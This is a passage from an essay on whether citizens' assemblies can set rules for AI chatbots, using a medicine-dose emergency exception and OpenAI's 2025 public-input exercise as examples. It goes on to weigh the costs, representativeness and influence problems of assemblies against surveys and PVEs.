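One of the Belgian panel's messages was that "AI must help people without replacing them." A government could use this as a goal, but a developer couldn't train a model on it without deciding what counts as replacing someone. The public principles that Huang and colleagues used to train a model were at least about how a chatbot should answer.

A conditional recommendation is easier to use. Suppose an assembly decides that an assistant should discuss a third person's doses when there are signs of an emergency, but should not keep that person's name. Training can teach the model when to discuss doses, but whether the company stores that name depends on its software and data policies, which engineers would have to change separately.

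The developer would then have to define "signs of an emergency". Severe drowsiness after taking two medicines probably counts, but a friend who is tired after a long flight probably doesn't. If members said they made the exception because a delay could kill, the developer can also apply it to a friend who has trouble breathing, even though no member mentioned breathing.

OpenAI's 2025 exercise provides the most detailed public account of this kind of interpretation. OpenAI tried two ways of turning participants' rankings and explanations into changes to its Model Spec. In the first, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the second, an AI model looked for disagreements between participants and the Spec, drafted changes, and kept those that improved agreement with the participants' rankings.

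The researcher inferred from one conversation that people would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. It matters for questions about doses, because someone who asks about a friend may be asking about themselves. But with many more participants, a researcher couldn't read every response, and the automated method can handle far more of them.

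When staff reviewed the proposals, they considered the company's safety policies, whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended, and risks that participants had not seen, such as large-scale political manipulation. They adopted only some of the changes, but this is probably the clearest case so far of public input changing the rules for a widely used AI system.

With an assembly, the developer could check its interpretation by taking a draft rule back to members, along with 20 new conversations and a trained model's answers. If members object to an answer, the developer can ask whether the rule is wrong or the model misapplied it. Members should also see how the new rule affects other rules, since a model that discusses doses more readily may become less careful about privacy. After release, the developer could report how often the model used the exception and whether this led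 to harm.

### Which decisions suit an assembly

Citizens' assemblies are much better suited to deciding what a society values, and how much risk it should accept to get it, than to finding out why a model has suddenly started giving dangerous answers. Questions about values and risk benefit from slow discussion among people with different lives. Diagnosing a fault is a job for specialists, who may have only hours, and describing it to a large group could help someone exploit it.

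An emergency response involves both kinds of judgement. Someone has to decide quickly whether to switch a model off, and that decision depends partly on how much disruption is acceptable for the people who rely on it. An assembly could set limits in advance. For example, it might let a company suspend all health answers for three days without consulting anyone, as long as the company directs users to other help. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether the company had respected the limits.

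This work has to happen in advance because the process can be slow. For the Belgian panel, more than four months passed between the invitations and the presentation of the results.

However, values and technical judgements can be hard to separate. Whether people accept a risk depends on how large they think it is, and the Irish case suggests that members may defer to whoever gives them the estimate. The pace of AI development, which Landemore wants an assembly to decide, is a question about acceptable risk, but experts disagree widely about how large the risk is. An organiser could present several estimates and ask members what they would recommend under each. If they would pause development at a 10% risk of catastrophe but not at 0.1%, that is a value judgement, and it remains useful when the estimates change.

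### Objections to assemblies

Assemblies are expensive. Itten and Mouter put the cost at €50,000 to €100,000 for a local assembly and €2 million to €5 million for a national one, compared with roughly €25,000 to €50,000 for an online consultation. At €3 million, an assembly of 100 people costs €30,000 per member. A large AI company could afford this for a few important questions, but not for each of the thousands of cases that annotators label.

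The comparison changes if we count participants' time. The Belgian panel's 60 members spent six days each, or 360 days in total. The 10,810 participants in the Dutch climate PVE spent 20 to 30 minutes each, or about 450 to 680 eight-hour days in total. An assembly concentrates this effort in a few people, which makes sense for questions that take days to understand but is wasteful for those that take only minutes.

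An assembly's small size is a weakness if the organiser wants to measure public opinion. Even with a random sample of 60, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Volunteers can also differ from people who decline, as Luxembourg's climate assembly showed. Defenders can fairly reply that an assembly is meant to find good reasons and workable rules, and that a survey can measure how many people agree with them. But then an organiser shouldn't present a vote of 48 to 12 as evidence that 80% of the public agrees.

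Organisers can influence an assembly through their choice of question, experts and moderators. An oversight committee limits this influence only if it is independent, and the Belgian committee included a Microsoft employee and a European Commission official. Letting members choose some of the speakers partly addresses the problem. The Irish assembly invited some experts its members proposed, although advisers selected most of the speakers.

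Other methods share this problem. An AI developer chooses the prompts that annotators see and writes their instructions, and researchers choose the options in a PVE. But outsiders can at least watch it happen in an assembly, while few get to watch a company write its instructions for annotators. Petit and Oleart were observing the panel, so they could describe how a moderator cut off a question about Israel's use of AI in war.

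Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that people in power can ignore an assembly's advice. President Macron promised to send the proposals of France's climate assembly to parliament "without filter" and later backtracked. The government adopted 10% of them unchanged, modified 37% and rejected 53%, according to Itten and Mouter. They attribute this partly to lobbying and partly to a lack of legal and financial checks, which left some proposals unfit to implement. An organiser can fix the lack of checks by having lawyers and engineers review the drafts before the final vote.

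The Irish assembly had more success. The prime minister immediately rejected its proposed tax on farm emissions, but a parliamentary committee endorsed most of the other recommendations, and the government's 2019 climate plan reflected several of them. Experts had already proposed all of these policies, so the government might have adopted some of them without the assembly.

Vague promises make disappointment more likely. In *Who is listening?*, de Vries, Mouter and colleagues (2026) compared seven Dutch PVEs on energy, which had 28,000 participants in total, and found that citizens and governments wanted different things from the process. People expected more from local PVEs than from regional or national ones, and criticised the local ones most often for being too narrow.

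A developer could avoid some of this by saying beforehand which decisions are open, when it will respond and whether the result is binding. It should give a reason for each recommendation it rejects. Before the assembly meets, it could also write down how it plans to handle cases like the drowsy friend. Anyone could then compare that plan with the rule it adopts to see whether the assembly made a difference.
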